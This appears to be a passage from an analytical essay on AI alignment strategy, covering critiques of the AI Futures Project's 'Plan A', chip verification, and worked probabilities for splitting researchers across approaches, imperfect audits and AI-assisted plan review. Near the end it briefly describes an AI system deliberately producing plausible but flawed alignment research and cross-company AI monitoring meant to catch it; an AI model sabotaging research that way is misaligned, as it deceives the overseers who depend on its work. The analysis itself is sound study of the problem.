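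Others doubt that the plan is politically feasible. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that American politicians would have to adopt the AI safety community's worldview by 2028, and that a government this alarmed might simply take over the AI companies. A reader of *AI 2040* on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that much of it was too strange to persuade policymakers. Alexander answers with the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. This is a good argument for writing the plan, but it doesn't make adoption likely. According to Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, has changed his estimate of the plan's chances.

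Marius Hobbhahn first thought that the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right, but then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is, and that nobody had a better plan. Greenblatt gives a stronger defence in a comment that Zvi quotes. He says the plan isn't likely to happen, but governments could still get much of the benefit by carrying it out partially or badly, because checking each other's data centres and being very open about research would help a lot. If he is right, the plan depends much less on every part succeeding than it seems to.

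Soares has the opposite worry, that Plan A would not be enough even if governments followed it. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to agree on wrong answers, and to press on when they should stop. He still thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to choose "Plan S", a complete shutdown. The AI Futures Project takes Plan S seriously but doubts that a shutdown would win support or last. One reader told the project that controlling chips would fail if researchers kept publishing better algorithms, and wanted governments to restrict what researchers share. Members of the project replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

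Some critics say that any control over computing power leads towards authoritarian government. Zvi concedes that the restrictions are a real drawback but doesn't think they amount to authoritarianism, and he asks critics for less restrictive ways to achieve the same goal. The project has a similar concern about going much slower, since stopping all improvement in chips and algorithms might require much harsher controls.

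Several rival plans need some of the same tools. A staff member at Lightcone, which helped with the project, prefers a version that tightly limits the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve. He thinks this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested developing and testing other proposals in the same detail, including *A Narrow Path* from the campaign group Control AI. Ways to find chips and verify what data centres are doing would help with most of these plans, including a shutdown, so verification is a good example of Wentworth's robust bottlenecks. Alexander says the technology could be ready in one to two years.

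### What makes alignment different from a vaccine

An alignment organisation may have a deadline, but unlike the vaccine laboratory in the earlier examples, it can't know when that deadline is. Suppose one approach takes three years and has a 20% chance of working, while another takes ten years and has a 50% chance. If the first will certainly finish in time, the second is better only if there is more than a 40% chance of having ten years. An organisation that expects superintelligence around 2030 should therefore choose the quick approach, while one that expects an agreement like Plan A to hold should choose the slow one. Having some people on each hedges against being wrong about politics as well as about the science.

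Senior researchers are scarce too. MIRI staff wrote that a good way to find a promising direction would be for hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, after which much of the field could move to whichever worked. But they found few people who could generate promising new ideas or run a large project mostly alone. Suppose the organisation with twelve researchers has only one such person, and a team without her gets half as much done per person. Splitting the researchers eight and four then gives 49.9% instead of 54.0%. A second approach still helps, but finding a second leader would help more than adding a third approach.

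Developers may also get no second attempt, because they may be unable to take back a very capable system that turns out to be misaligned after its release. Anthropic's Bumpers strategy is the best answer to this concern, but it is meant for early systems, so the disagreement is mainly about how long people will be able to correct their mistakes.

The lack of a clear test makes this worse. Alignment researchers usually have to rely on a *proxy*, something they can measure that may not match what they care about, such as a model's behaviour during an audit. Suppose each team always produces a system it believes is aligned, and a final test passes every aligned system and some that aren't. The organisation releases the first team's system if it passes. If it fails, the organisation releases the second team's system if that one passes.

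| | Releases an aligned system | Releases a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Test passes 5% of misaligned systems, 12 on the first approach | 47.5% | 2.6% |
| Test passes 5% of misaligned systems, 8 and 4 | 53.5% | 5.0% |
| Test passes 30% of misaligned systems, 12 on the first approach | 47.5% | 15.7% |
| Test passes 30% of misaligned systems, 8 and 4 | 50.8% | 26.7% |

With the better test, adding a second approach raises the chance of success by 6 percentage points and the chance of releasing a misaligned system by 2.4. With the worse test, it raises the chance of success by 3.3 points and the chance of releasing a misaligned system by 11, because a misaligned second candidate might pass the test. An organisation that can safely choose not to release a system should improve the test before it adds approaches. The decision is harder if a less careful competitor will release its own system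 anyway.

### Does automated research make extra approaches cheap?

AI systems can now do some alignment research, which could change how an organisation divides its people. Suppose AI assistants let each of the twelve researchers do five times as much. Putting everyone on the first approach now gives a 50% chance of success, and more effort would not raise it because the approach has only a 50% chance of being viable. Putting eight researchers on the first approach and four on the second gives 65%, and putting four on each of the three gives 68%. The third approach, which was not worth a single researcher before, is now worth pursuing.

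Even unlimited labour couldn't raise the chance of success above 68.5%, since there is a 31.5% chance that none of the three approaches is viable. Raising it further would take a new approach with different weaknesses, which extra labour won't necessarily produce. The AI research agents that proposed 1,601 fixes for known alignment problems mostly suggested variations on a few familiar methods. An organisation could ask its agents for approaches that don't share a particular assumption, or give different agents different starting points, but somebody would still have to check that the approaches really differ.

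Judging plans may then become the main limit. In a text on how people can supervise AI systems on difficult tasks, CeSIA imagines an AI that produces a thousand alignment plans. CeSIA argues that checking a plan is generally easier than devising one but still very hard, and that people would need AI help to do it.

Suppose ten of the thousand plans are sound, and the organisation's senior staff have time to examine 20 properly. If they pick 20 at random, they have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one sound plan. An AI reviewer that approves 90% of sound plans and 10% of unsound ones would leave 108 plans to pick from, and raise the chance to about 85%. But if the reviewer has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the plans, it might approve half of the unsound ones. That would leave 504 plans, and the chance would be about 31%.

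As well as making honest mistakes, an AI system might deliberately produce alignment research that looks good but isn't. To guard against this, Plan A, as Alexander describes it, would have AI systems from other companies and countries watch the researchers, have people investigate anything suspicious, and focus early work on making the systems trustworthy enough to do the rest. These measures make cheating harder, but they don't help if every reviewer finds the same wrong answer convincing, which is what Soares expects.

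Moving researchers from the approaches to judging results lowers the chance that an approach succeeds, but by less when everyone has AI assistants. Without assistants, moving three of the twelve researchers would lower that chance from 54.0% to 48.5%. With assistants that multiply everyone's work by five, the same move would lower it from 68.2% to 67.3%.
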